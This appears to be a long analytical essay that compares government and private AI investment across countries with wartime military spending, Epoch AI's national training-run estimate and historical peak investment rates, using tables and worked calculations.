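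### The main commitments

The table lists each plan as its sponsors announced it. The last column counts only public money, averaged over the years of the plan, as a share of GDP for about 2026.

| Country | Announced sum | Public part | Period | Public money per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $500 billion, Stargate (January 2025) | None | 4 years | 0% |
| China | ¥1 trillion, Bank of China's AI plan (January 2025) | All, as finance from a state-owned bank | 5 years | 0.14% |
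| European Union | €30 billion, gigafactories (2026) | Up to €10 billion | About 4 years | 0.01% |
| France | €109 billion (February 2025) | €10 billion | 5 years for the public part | 0.07% |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion, Spending Review (June 2025) | All | About 4 years | 0.02% |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion, AI and chips (November 2024) | All, of which ¥4 trillion is loans, guarantees and similar support | 7 years | 0.2% |
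| South Korea | ₩10.1 trillion, budget proposal for 2026 | All | 1 year | 0.4% |
| India | ₹104 billion, IndiaAI Mission (March 2024) | All | 5 years | 0.006% |
| Canada | C$2.4 billion (April 2024) | All | About 5 years | 0.015% |
| Saudi Arabia | $40 billion, possible fund (March 2024) | Sovereign wealth fund | Not stated | 3% of one year's GDP in total |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to €50 billion, in France (February 2025) | Mainly a sovereign wealth fund | Not stated | 9% of one year's GDP in total |

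The figures in the table aren't equally firm. South Korea's figure is a single year's budget, while the World Economic Forum (2024) reported only that Saudi Arabia "may establish" its fund. Much of Japan's money is for chip factories that also serve other industries. Stargate is included because President Trump announced it at the White House, but private companies are paying for it.

Direct US public spending on AI is small. In an Assemblée nationale committee record, a French deputy put federal funding for civilian AI research at several billion dollars a year, or 0.01–0.02% of US GDP. Military AI spending is additional.

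The commitments vary in progress as well as size. Stargate's first large site, at Abilene, was complete by about November 2026. By the end of 2025, India had made more than 38,000 AI chips available at subsidised prices, and Japan had approved about ¥1.7 trillion for one chipmaker, Rapidus, which produced its first test transistors that year. The EU has not yet awarded a gigafactory contract.

### France's €109 billion

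President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment at a summit in Paris in February 2025. French GDP is about €3 trillion, so the announced total is about 3.6% of one year's output. That is several times the share of US GDP spent on Apollo or the Manhattan Project in its peak year.

Most of the money was foreign. Reuters listed up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. The list also included money that Amazon had already pledged the previous May. The public part was €10 billion from Bpifrance, the state investment bank, according to Goodwin's *AI Action Summit 2025* (2025). Bpifrance planned to invest it by 2029.

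| Step | Amount | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | €109 billion | 3.6% |
| Without the UAE and Brookfield | €39 billion | 1.3% |
| Public part only | €10 billion | 0.33% |
| Public part per year, 2025–29 | €2 billion | 0.07% |

Even the €2 billion a year differs from ordinary government spending, because Bpifrance uses it to buy stakes in AI companies, directly or through specialised funds, and hopes to sell them at a profit.

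The state has budgeted much less. The French national auditor, the Cour des comptes, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the government had allocated €1.1 billion to its AI strategy for 2023–2025, a third less than it had first announced. That is about 0.01% of GDP a year. Ministries were slow to start most of the schemes, and by the end of June 2025 they had used only 35% of the money, or about €385 million. The government announced another €655 million in June 2026, according to a written question from a member of parliament (Valentin, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026).

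Foreign money should be excluded from estimates of what the French state has committed, but not from estimates of how much companies will build in France. If investors spend the whole €109 billion by 2031, investment will average about €16 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP.

It is too early to tell whether they will. In January 2026, France's ministry responsible for AI reported that developers were seeking 28.6 GW of power for data centres and had secured sites and grid commitments for 5.8 GW (Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, *Rencontres des Centres de données*, 2026). At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, the full 28.6 GW would cost nearly $1.2 trillion, about a third of French GDP, so developers will presumably never build most of it.

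Energy Connects' *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* reports that the UAE-backed project has since doubled its planned capacity to 3 GW. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, has also promised €45 billion for 3.1 GW by 2031, according to GDN Online's *France attracts $108bn foreign investment*. That is about €15 billion per gigawatt, too little to include the chips.

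### The EU's seven gigafactories

The European Union's plan for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running AI models, also involves less public money than the headline figure suggests. In February 2025 the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) announced "a new European fund of €20 billion" for them. By December, Euronews (2025) was reporting that private investors would provide about 70% of this. The total has since risen to €30 billion and the number of sites from four or five to seven, so the average budget per site has barely changed.

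A third of the €30 billion is public. The EU will pay up to €500 million for each of four medium-sized sites and up to €1 billion for each of three larger ones, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026):

$$4 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 1.0 = 5 \text{ billion euros}$$

National governments have to match the EU's contribution, bringing public funding to €10 billion. EU GDP is about €19 trillion, so this is 0.05% of one year's output, or 0.01% a year over four years. Public and private funding together total €30 billion, or roughly $35 billion, which is less than the cost of a one-gigawatt American data center campus.

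Only €1 billion of the EU's share is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's post-2027 budget, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The EU and its members promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but the companies have to raise the construction money themselves. Sites have up to 18 months after signing a contract to start operating, so most of the first public payments probably won't fall due before 2028.

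The EU limits its own purchases to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To use the full €5 billion, the seven sites would have to buy at least €29 billion of equipment, leaving almost none of the €30 billion for buildings. If equipment is about two-thirds of the €30 billion, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, the EU can spend only about €3.4 billion. Either the sites will cost more than €30 billion or the public contribution will be smaller than advertised.

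Bidding has been slow. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the EU had received no offers and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. This is only weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. In November the EU postponed the deadline for the four medium-sized sites again, to February 2027, because some member states hadn't finished approving their share of the money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). By then at least one group, made up of Nokia, Telia and three other firms, had announced that it would bid to build one gigafactory spread over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan (2026), *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

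An earlier EU programme gives some reason for doubt. According to a report by the French Sénat, the EU planned in 2018 to spend €1.5 billion on facilities for testing AI, but by 2024 it had committed €111 million, to four facilities that weren't yet operating.

### Which commitments reach a budget?

Governments often add grants and loans together, even though a grant costs taxpayers its full amount and a loan may cost them nothing.

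| Form of support | Example | What the budget records |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or purchase | EU purchases of computing time | The full sum, when the government pays |
| Loan | Part of Japan's ¥10 trillion | In the US, the expected loss; in the EU, usually more debt but no larger deficit |
| Guarantee | South Korea's guaranteed bonds for a technology fund | In the US, the expected loss; elsewhere often nothing until a borrower defaults |
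| State equity | Bpifrance's stakes in AI companies | Usually an exchange of cash for an asset, so no spending |
| Sovereign wealth fund | MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund | Normally nothing, because the fund has its own accounts |
| Tax relief | Immediate write-offs in the US | Lower revenue, never spending |

If the US government lends $10 billion and expects to lose 5% of it, the federal budget records a cost of about $500 million, even though the government would announce the loan as $10 billion.

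Governments can also change the form of their support later. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised the company as grants.

South Korea is setting up a ₩150 trillion fund for AI, chips and other technologies over five years, equal to more than 1% of GDP a year. Half the money is to come from state-guaranteed bonds, and these guarantees are larger than the country's AI budget. The government planned to put only about ₩30 trillion of the fund into AI, or 0.2% of GDP a year.

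The US government's largest support for AI is probably tax relief. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable profits in the year they buy it, instead of over about six years. Goldman Sachs estimates US AI investment at just under $600 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of that is equipment, a 21% tax rate makes the deduction worth about $84 billion. The ordinary schedule would allow a fifth of that, $17 billion, in the first year. The difference, $67 billion, is 0.2% of GDP, far more than the government spends on civilian AI research.

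But most of that $67 billion is postponed tax. Companies that deduct everything now have nothing left to deduct later, so the lasting cost to the government is roughly the interest on that tax. The calculation also assumes companies have enough taxable profit to use the deduction.

### Total AI investment by country

Countries rank very differently by total AI investment, public and private. Roeloffs, in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, reports TS Lombard's 2026 estimates of this investment as a share of GDP. The dollar amounts below are those shares multiplied by each economy's approximate GDP, except the U.S. amount, which comes from TS Lombard's $800 billion world total.

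| Economy | Share of GDP | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2% | Over $640 billion |
| Norway | 0.7% | $4 billion |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.7% | $9 billion |
| China | 0.4% | $80 billion |
| Eurozone | 0.2% | $35 billion |
| Canada | 0.15% | $4 billion |

TS Lombard's estimate covers AI and data centre infrastructure. The American share is far above Epoch AI's 0.8%, so it probably includes data centre spending unrelated to AI. Norway's high position means little because one medium-sized campus can move a small country several places up the list, and $4 billion would pay for only about 100 megawatts of data centre capacity.

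The American figure is well supported. Goldman Sachs's estimate of $600 billion is 1.8% of GDP, close to TS Lombard's 1.9%. But the two firms disagree about other countries. Goldman Sachs puts the world total at about $1 trillion, which leaves about $400 billion for the rest of the world, while TS Lombard's figures leave at most $160 billion. The five other economies in the table account for $132 billion of that, leaving $28 billion for Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, the UAE and all remaining countries. That looks too low, given that Microsoft alone has pledged to invest $30 billion in Britain over four years.

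If Goldman Sachs is right, countries other than the United States invest about 0.44% of their combined GDP in AI, not the 0.18% that TS Lombard estimates. China's 0.4% would then be about average for that group, and TS Lombard's figures for some countries would probably be too low. By either estimate, the American share is at least four times the average elsewhere.

Other evidence also points to a large American lead. Apricitas (2026), a newsletter on economic data, found that investment in computers was still below its 2022 peak in Canada and Britain and had not risen rapidly in the EU or Japan. Capital Economics, a research firm, estimates that AI added only 0.1–0.2% to GDP in Britain and the eurozone over the past year. It puts China alongside the United States at the centre of the boom, whereas Apricitas calls the boom almost uniquely American. The disagreement is partly about growth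 versus size, since Chinese investment in software and information technology rose by 20% in a year but from a much lower level.

### Why the American lead is private

Most of the companies that can pay for a buildout of this size are in the United States. When the boom began, hyperscalers already had large profits from advertising, online shopping and cloud services, as well as data centre businesses they could expand. European governments have tried to create similar investment with far less money. The French Sénat counts more than €5.2 billion of announced investment in France by Microsoft and Amazon together, over twice what the French state budgeted for its national AI strategy between 2018 and 2025.

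American AI developers can also raise money more easily. Valentin quotes the Stanford AI Index's figure of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025, about 0.9% of GDP. The figure mostly measures money investors put into AI companies, so, like the developers' computing bills, it shouldn't be added to the hyperscalers' capex.

Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that American investors have stopped demanding extra returns for the risk of owning shares, and so will fund heavy losses in the hope of a breakthrough. It describes AI investment in China as faltering. It also argues for public funding, because users rather than developers keep most of the benefit from AI models, so private companies invest less than would be best for society. That argument is stronger for China than for the United States, where a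 shortage of private investment is hard to see.

Open Future notes that Europe's gigafactory rules let hyperscalers be major customers, because European demand may not fill the sites at first. A programme meant to reduce dependence on American cloud companies could therefore come to depend on them for revenue.

### Why China's share is hard to measure

Estimates of Chinese public support for AI vary severalfold. A French deputy spoke of several tens of billions of dollars, according to the Assemblée nationale record. Capital Economics, in figures reprinted by Jordan Daily, said China could allocate up to €120 billion of "fiscal funding", or 0.7% of GDP, within months.

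The higher figure should be treated with caution. At 2025 exchange rates, €120 billion was about one trillion yuan, which is also the size of two well-known Chinese programmes. One is the Bank of China's five-year plan, which is largely finance that companies have to repay. The other is a state-backed venture capital fund that covers many technologies and is due to run for 20 years. If the estimate comes from either programme, the money is not ordinary government spending and will not be available within months.

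State ownership makes double counting easy. Suppose a government fund invests ¥10 billion in a data centre company, a state bank lends it ¥20 billion, and the company spends the ¥30 billion on a new site. Adding the investment, the loan and the company's capital spending gives ¥60 billion, twice what the site cost.

State ownership can also hide spending. China's three big telecom companies are state-owned and build data centres partly to meet government goals, but they can pay for them from customers' phone bills. No ministry's AI budget includes that investment, a state-owned grid company's new power line, or a local government's cheap land. An American developer would have to pay for its land, and often for its grid connection, and would count both in the cost of the campus.

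A share of GDP compares yuan with yuan, so exchange rates don't distort it, but it doesn't measure how much computing the money buys, which depends on local prices. If land, construction and power connections cost half as much in China as in the United States, and chips cost the same, a one-gigawatt campus would cost about $34 billion instead of $41 billion. TS Lombard's $80 billion would then buy 2.3 GW rather than 2 GW, which hardly changes the comparison. If chips also cost half as much, it would buy 3.9 GW, but American spending of $640 billion would still buy four times as much. Chinese chips are also usually less capable than the American chips that export controls keep out, so a gigawatt in China may provide less computing.

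Counting computing power directly avoids some of these problems. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%. That ratio of 7.5 to one is close to the eight to one in TS Lombard's spending figures. The match is partly luck, since the first ratio covers equipment built up over years and the second a single year's spending. The estimate would also miss secret or unreported Chinese sites. Still, for China to be investing as much as the United States, hidden state support would have to be several times the Chinese spending that TS Lombard counts.

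## How much could a state spend on AI if it mobilised as for war?

In the Second World War, the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan each spent between 42% and 76% of national output on the war. That is at least a hundred times the share almost any government now spends on AI. A state that tried to spend that much on AI would run out of chips to buy long before it ran out of money. The Cold War, when American defence spending averaged almost 10% of GDP over eighteen years, is a more realistic guide to what a determined government could sustain.

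### Military shares in the two world wars

The first column below gives the usual figures, from the economic historian Mark Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998). The other two columns come from his earlier article, *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988), which made the figures for four of the countries comparable.

| Country | Peak military share, usual measure | Used in the war, net basis | Supplied from home, net basis |
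|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% (1943–44) | 47% | 54% |
| Britain | 55% (1943) | 57% | 47% |
| Soviet Union | 61% (1942–43) | 76% | 66% |
| Germany | 70% (1943) | 76% | 60% |
| Japan | 76% (1944) | – | – |

"Net basis" means that Harrison divided spending by net national product, which leaves out indirect taxes and the wearing out of machines and buildings. In wartime America, this was more than a fifth smaller than gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP, so the same spending was a larger share of it. Spending equal to 42% of GNP was 54% of net national product (42% divided by 0.78).

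The last two columns differ because of aid and plunder. When the United States sent Britain a tank, both countries counted it as their own military spending. Germany drew heavily on the resources of the countries it occupied.

These details can reverse a ranking. The historian Berenice Carroll had earlier found that Britain committed 64% of its income to the war and the United States 42%, but she used net income for Britain and gross income for the United States. Harrison corrected this and other errors and found that the United States had supplied a larger share from its own production than Britain.

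*The Economics of World War I* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2005) puts peak government spending, civilian and military combined, at 64% of GDP in Britain in 1916, 59% in Germany in 1917 and 17% in the United States in 1918. Subtracting each government's 1913 share leaves roughly 56%, 49% and 15% for the war. Poorer countries such as Russia kept worse accounts and are missing from the comparison, and Japan did little of the fighting.

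### Was the American peak 38% or more than 40%?

American defence spending was 37.9% of GDP in fiscal 1944, according to *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, a table built on Treasury and budget office data. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) gives a figure above 40% for both 1943 and 1944.

The gap probably has more to do with how defence is defined than with fiscal years running from July to June. Fiscal 1944 fell entirely within two calendar years that were both above 40%, so the difference in dates can't explain much. Brauer (2019), in *U.S. military expenditure data*, warns that government agencies' budgets can miss some of the resources a country uses for defence, and points to the national accounts as an alternative.

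A third official figure, 35.8%, covers the cost of the war alone. *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (Daggett, 2010) reaches it by subtracting average military spending in the three years before the war from total military spending, which was 37.5% in 1945. Any of these figures will do for a comparison with AI. The difference between 36% and 42% is large in dollars, but both are far beyond what any company or government has proposed spending on AI.

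Price controls make wartime shares of GDP harder to interpret. GDP values goods at the prices people pay, and the government held many prices down during the war. Suppose the accounts show $42 of war goods and $58 of civilian goods, but shoppers would have paid 20% more for the civilian goods without controls. At those higher prices the civilian goods are worth about $70, and the war's share falls from 42% to 38%. Controls also make real output look too high if statisticians miss black-market prices or a decline in quality.

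In 1958 prices, which were free of the wartime controls, the American share in 1944 was 45%. This is partial evidence that the controls didn't create the high figure. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, weapons became cheaper while food became much more expensive, so military spending at wartime prices greatly understated how much of the country's production went to the army.

### Where the resources came from

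The United States had many idle workers when it began to mobilise. According to the Independent Institute, 17.6% of the labour force was either unemployed or in defence work in fiscal 1940, and nearly all of these people were unemployed. By 1943 to 1945 the combined share was more than 40%, nearly all in uniform or war jobs. Idle factories also reopened. American output grew by about half between 1939 and 1944, and Harrison calculates that this growth supplied two-thirds of the increase in war spending.

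The other third of the increase had to come out of civilian uses. Household consumption kept rising, according to official figures, so most of the cuts probably fell on civilian investment. Britain had less spare capacity and had to take almost half of the increase from existing uses.

Rockoff (2012), in *America's Economic Way of War*, uses the trade-off between guns and butter to explain the difference. A country with idle resources can make more guns without giving up butter. At full employment, each extra gun means giving up more butter than the last, because managers have to use less suitable workers and machines. The Soviet Union was already short of labour in the late 1930s, so it could rearm only by cutting what its people consumed.

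Governments also had to get hold of the money. Labonte (2004), in *Financing Issues and Economic Effects of American Wars*, lists four ways: higher taxes, cuts to other programmes, borrowing from the public and creating money. Taxes and cuts take about as much demand out of the economy as the war spending adds. The United States used all four:

- Federal receipts tripled, from 6.8% of GDP in fiscal 1940 to 20.9% in 1944, which paid for just under half of that year's outlays.
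- Federal spending on everything except defence fell from 8.1% of GDP to 5.8%.
- The deficit reached 30% of GDP in 1943, and the debt held by the public rose from 44% of GDP in 1940 to 109% in 1946.
- The Federal Reserve bought government bonds with newly created money, which gave banks more reserves with which to buy bonds themselves.

Conscription kept part of the cost of war out of government budgets. A drafted soldier who would have enlisted only for higher pay in effect paid a tax equal to the difference.

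Governments organised very little war production through spending alone. By the middle of 1942, American agencies had signed war contracts worth more than the country's entire output in 1941, and they were competing with one another for materials. The United States took eighteen months to set up a working system of controls on contracts, industrial materials, wages and prices, along with consumer rationing. Factories filled orders according to priority ratings, and the Manhattan Project had one of the highest. Britain went further and allocated workers directly. Even so, both countries built some war factories that stood idle for lack of workers or materials.

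### How long it lasted

American defence spending stayed above 35% of GDP for three fiscal years, 1943 to 1945. It fell to 19% in 1946 and 5.5% in 1947. Britain held its share above 50% for four years. Harrison doubts that the Soviet Union could have sustained its 1942 effort for more than a year, and the German and Japanese economies collapsed soon after their peaks.

During the Cold War the United States spent less but sustained it for much longer. Defence spending reached about 14% of GDP in fiscal 1953, at the end of the Korean War. Daggett puts the cost of the war itself at 4.2% of GDP in its peak year, so most of the spending went to a general military buildup. Defence spending averaged 9.7% of GDP from 1953 to 1970 and didn't fall below 7% until 1972.

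The country could afford this spending. Federal receipts, mostly 16–19% of GDP and close to their wartime level, covered nearly all of the government's outlays, including defence. Debt held by the public fell from 59% to 28% of GDP over the same years. A state that wanted to spend 10% of GDP on AI for two decades would have a peacetime precedent for raising the money, but it would have to find the 10% on top of spending on pensions and health care, which is much higher now than in the 1950s.

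### Is war spending an upper bound for AI?

A wartime military budget can show how much a state is able to invest if most of it goes on equipment rather than wages. This was the case in the United States, which spent three times as much on munitions as on military pay in 1943, but less so in Germany, which spent less on munitions than on pay in 1942. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2008, Historical Tables* puts US defence spending on physical capital, meaning weapons, equipment and construction, at 30.3% of GDP in fiscal 1943, more than four-fifths of the defence total.

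This is the closest match in the defence budget to AI investment, and it changes the comparison with the Cold War a good deal.

| Level of spending | Share of US GDP | Equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All military spending, 1943–44 | 42% | $14 trillion a year |
| Military equipment and construction, fiscal 1943 | 30% | $10 trillion |
| All defence, fiscal 1953 | 14% | $4.7 trillion |
| All defence, average for 1953–70 | 9.7% | $3.2 trillion |
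| Defence equipment and construction, average for 1952–63 | 3.9% | $1.3 trillion |
| US data centres, computers and communications equipment, 2026 | 2.5% | $840 billion |
| The part of this above trend, third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% | $430 billion |

As a share of GDP, American investment in computing is already nearly two-thirds of what the country invested in military hardware and bases during the most intense years of the Cold War. Van Nieuwerburgh projects data centre investment of 3.63% of GDP, which would almost match that Cold War level without any mobilisation.

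The wartime figures are a ceiling on what a government can take from its people, and a much weaker guide to how fast it can buy one particular product. American munitions output grew more than eightfold in real terms between 1941 and 1943, but it drew on much of the country's existing industry. Before the war, the Soviet Union had placed defence orders throughout civilian industry so that ordinary factories could switch to military production immediately.

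Car plants cannot switch to making AI chips, which come from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than three years to build. The industry is also already expanding at a wartime pace. The world's stock of AI computing triples each year, though part of that growth comes from better designs rather than more chips. A government would be adding money to a supply chain with little spare capacity.

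When spending grows faster than output, the price makes up the difference:

$$\text{growth in price} = \frac{\text{growth in spending}}{\text{growth in output}}$$

If a state helped push chip spending up sixfold in a year when manufacturers could only triple their output, the price would double. AI's share of GDP would rise sixfold, but half of the money would go to higher prices. Price controls could limit what Nvidia charges, since it is an American company, but they wouldn't increase the supply of chips, and the US government has no legal power to requisition a factory in Taiwan.

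Italy's military share of national output never rose above 23%, even though the regime was fighting for its survival. Harrison attributes this to the loss of imported coal, oil and other materials rather than lack of effort. The United States could face a similar constraint, because a war over Taiwan might give it its strongest motive to mobilise for AI while cutting off most of its chip supply.

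Over five or ten years the limit would loosen, because a government could pay for chip factories and power stations as well as data centres. But total mobilisation has never lasted that long, and Broadberry and Harrison think it unlikely that any country will again devote half its income to war. Since 1945, a rich country has been able to buy devastating force, as nuclear weapons, for a few billion dollars.

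### Epoch AI's "AI Manhattan Project"

Epoch AI's July 2025 study of a national AI project assumes far less spending than a wartime mobilisation would involve. Berg and Ho based their low budget on the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, and their high budget on NASA's, 0.8%. When the study was published, these shares equalled $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho then asked how large a training run the government could carry out by the end of 2027, given enough political support and investment.

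Their calculation starts with three years of spending at $244 billion. Four-fifths of the money buys hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip provides 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price, and this improves by 30% a year. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. A final factor of two comes from using 8-bit numbers, which chips handle twice as fast as 16-bit ones:

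$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times 244 \times 10^9 \times 2.2 \times 10^{10} \times 8.64 \times 10^6 \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

Berg and Ho also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, and estimated that the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They say these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. At the 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision used in the first calculation, the total would be only about 1.9 × 10²⁹. That is close to the study's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which is roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest run known in mid-2025. On the existing trend, companies would have reached this size about two years later.

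#### Would there be enough power?

Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. They assume the hardest case, with every chip on one site. American companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027, and other countries have built around 10 GW within a small area. The installed plants might cost $8 billion, little enough that the government could pay extra to build them faster. It could also take power from existing plants near the site and use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first.

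The 7.4 GW figure looks too low. In Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, each gigawatt supports about $28 billion of computing hardware, so 7.4 GW would support roughly $207 billion. But the project spends $586 billion on hardware, enough for about 21 GW. The figure is probably low because Berg and Ho applied the 40% utilisation to electricity as well as to speed. A chip running at 40% of its theoretical maximum speed can still draw most of its full power. Without that reduction, their figure would be 18.5 GW, and the planned gas plants would cover less than half of it.

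That makes power a much more serious obstacle than the study suggests, but it doesn't rule the project out, since the government could spread the run over several sites.

#### The study's own caveats

Berg and Ho don't predict or recommend a national project. They warn that a conflict over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips, and that so much extra demand could raise prices, which they don't account for in their calculation. They also point out that some work has to happen in sequence. Before a very large run, developers do smaller ones to learn what goes wrong at each size, and a bigger budget does little to shorten this process. These smaller runs are part of the reason GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected.

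### What a state could still add

Private companies' spending has overtaken the study's budget. The study's 0.4% and 0.8% of American GDP would come to $132 billion and $264 billion in 2026, while American AI investment is already about $430 billion above its pre-boom trend. The five hyperscalers will spend some $800 billion worldwide in 2026, though not all of it on AI. That is more than the $732 billion the project would have spent in three years. A new federal programme of the project's size would add to the existing boom and bid against private companies for the same chips.

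Companies haven't pooled their chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even without any new spending, and move progress forward by about a year.

That seems plausible, but a state would have to take over a lot of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power. If the larger of the two companies had 10% of the world total, a project 4.5 times as big would need 60% of US AI computing power. Much of that is already used for other work, and it is spread over many sites. The largest site, Colossus 2, has only 1.25 GW, so the government would have to train one model across distant data centres.

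Renting would be far cheaper than building. At the $13 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI paid for a year of computing in 2025, renting 20 GW for 100 days would cost about $71 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. The actual cost would be higher, because the owners would want compensation for turning away customers. The state could also pool existing chips only once. After that, the project could grow no faster than the supply of new chips. If the government kept the pooled chips for years, companies would lose much of the revenue they use to buy more.

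## How much of its output can a country invest?

China has invested more than 40% of its GDP in most years since the early 2000s, almost twice the American rate, in peacetime. If the United States matched that rate, its investment would rise by $6.2 trillion a year, over seven times what it now spends on data centres, computers and communications equipment. Consumption would have to fall by about a quarter at first, and most of the resulting boost to growth would fade within twenty years.

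### The highest peacetime rates

The investment rate in the World Bank's *Gross capital formation (% of GDP)* covers buildings, machines and roads, plus any increase in inventories (goods in stock).

| Country | Highest rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 46.9% (1984) | 22.5% (2025) |
| China | 46.6% (2011) | 40.6% (2024) |
| South Korea | 43.3% (third quarter of 1991) | 29.6% (third quarter of 2025) |
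| Japan | 34.0% (late 1990) | 27.6% (third quarter of 2025) |
| Soviet Union | 27–29% (from about 1960), without inventories | – |
| United States | – | 21.8% (2024) |

The Asian figures are national accounts data compiled by CEIC in *China Investment*, *Singapore Investment*, *South Korea Investment* and *Japan Investment*. South Korea's peak is for one quarter, so its best full year was probably a little lower. Japan's series starts in 1980, after the period of fast growth when its rate was higher, close to 40% around 1970.

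According to Yicai Global's *Is China's Investment Really That Unproductive?*, China invested an average of 43% of its output from 2000 to 2018, compared with 22% in advanced countries. The rate has since fallen. Trading Economics shows that fixed investment peaked in 2024, and the economy kept growing in 2025, so the 2025 rate was probably about 39%.

The American rate is slightly below the median of 23.4% for 185 countries in Factshot's *How much of the economy goes to investment?*, which republishes World Bank data. AI had not raised that rate by 2025, when private investment was 17.7% of GDP, down from 18.6% in 2022 (FRED, *Shares of gross domestic product*). The 2026 figure may be higher, since business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

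The Soviet figure needs the most care because planners set the prices. They taxed consumer goods heavily and machinery lightly, which made investment look like a smaller share of output than it was. Suppose a country makes machines that cost 30 roubles and consumer goods that cost 70, so investment is 30% of output. A 40% tax on the consumer goods raises their price to 98 and lowers the investment share to 23%, though the factories have made the same things. The 27–29% figure is a Western estimate. Factories also passed off slightly altered machines as new models at higher prices, so some of the apparent growth in Soviet investment was inflation.

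The measured investment rate depends on the prices used in market economies too. Singapore's rate in 1960 was 11.3% in the national accounts but 46% in the Penn World Table, which revalues each country's output at common international prices (FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Singapore*). The lower figure is easier to believe, because households consumed 90.4% of GDP the following year, according to CEIC's *Singapore Private Consumption*.

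### How they paid for it

A country can invest only what it saves plus what it borrows from abroad. High-investment countries relied mostly on their own saving, and their governments did a lot to raise it.

Soviet planners ordered more steel and fewer shoes. Singapore made workers and employers pay into a state pension fund, and by 1984, when investment peaked, their combined contribution was 50% of wages up to a limit. China and South Korea kept interest rates on bank deposits low and made it hard to move money abroad. State-controlled banks could then lend the deposits at low rates to firms and projects the government favoured, so households in effect subsidised the borrowers. South Korea also borrowed heavily from abroad in its early decades, and Singapore attracted foreign companies that built their own factories.

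Fast growth made this bearable. If output grows by 8% a year for twenty years and consumption falls from 90% of GDP to 45%, people still consume 2.3 times as much as before. Japan had a smaller fall in household consumption, from 75.8% of GDP in early 1955 to a low of 49.3% in 1997 (CEIC's *Japan Private Consumption*), while living standards rose greatly.

The United States would have neither advantage, because its economy grows much more slowly and foreigners couldn't lend it enough. According to CEIC's *China Gross Savings Rate*, China saved 43.4% of GDP in 2024. That was 2.8 points more than it invested, a surplus of about $550 billion a year. Even if China lent all of it to American builders, it would cover less than a tenth of the $6.2 trillion.

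### What if the United States invested like China?

If the United States raised investment from 21.8% to 40.6% of GDP without borrowing more from abroad, consumption by households and government would fall from 78.2% of GDP to 59.4%, a drop of 24%. If the government did not cut its services, households would have to cut their spending by about 28%.

The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, shows what the country would get in return. Output depends on capital and labour, and each extra machine adds less than the last because there are fewer workers to run it. Investment has to replace the capital that wears out and equip a growing economy. The stock of capital stops rising relative to output when investment is just enough to do both:

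$$sY = (g + \delta)K \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{K}{Y} = \frac{s}{g + \delta}$$

Here $s$ is the investment rate, $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $g$ is the economy's long-run growth rate and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With growth of 2.5% and wear of 5%, a rate of 21.8% supports capital worth 2.9 years of output, and 40.6% supports 5.4 years. If capital earns a third of national income, as economists commonly assume, the path between the two looks like this:

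| Years after the change | Extra growth per year | Output, against the old path | Consumption, against the old path | Return on capital, after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 points | 0% | −24% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 1.0 points | +16% | −12% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 0.5 points | +24% | −6% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 0.2 points | +32% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Eventually | 0 | +36% | +4% | 1.2% |

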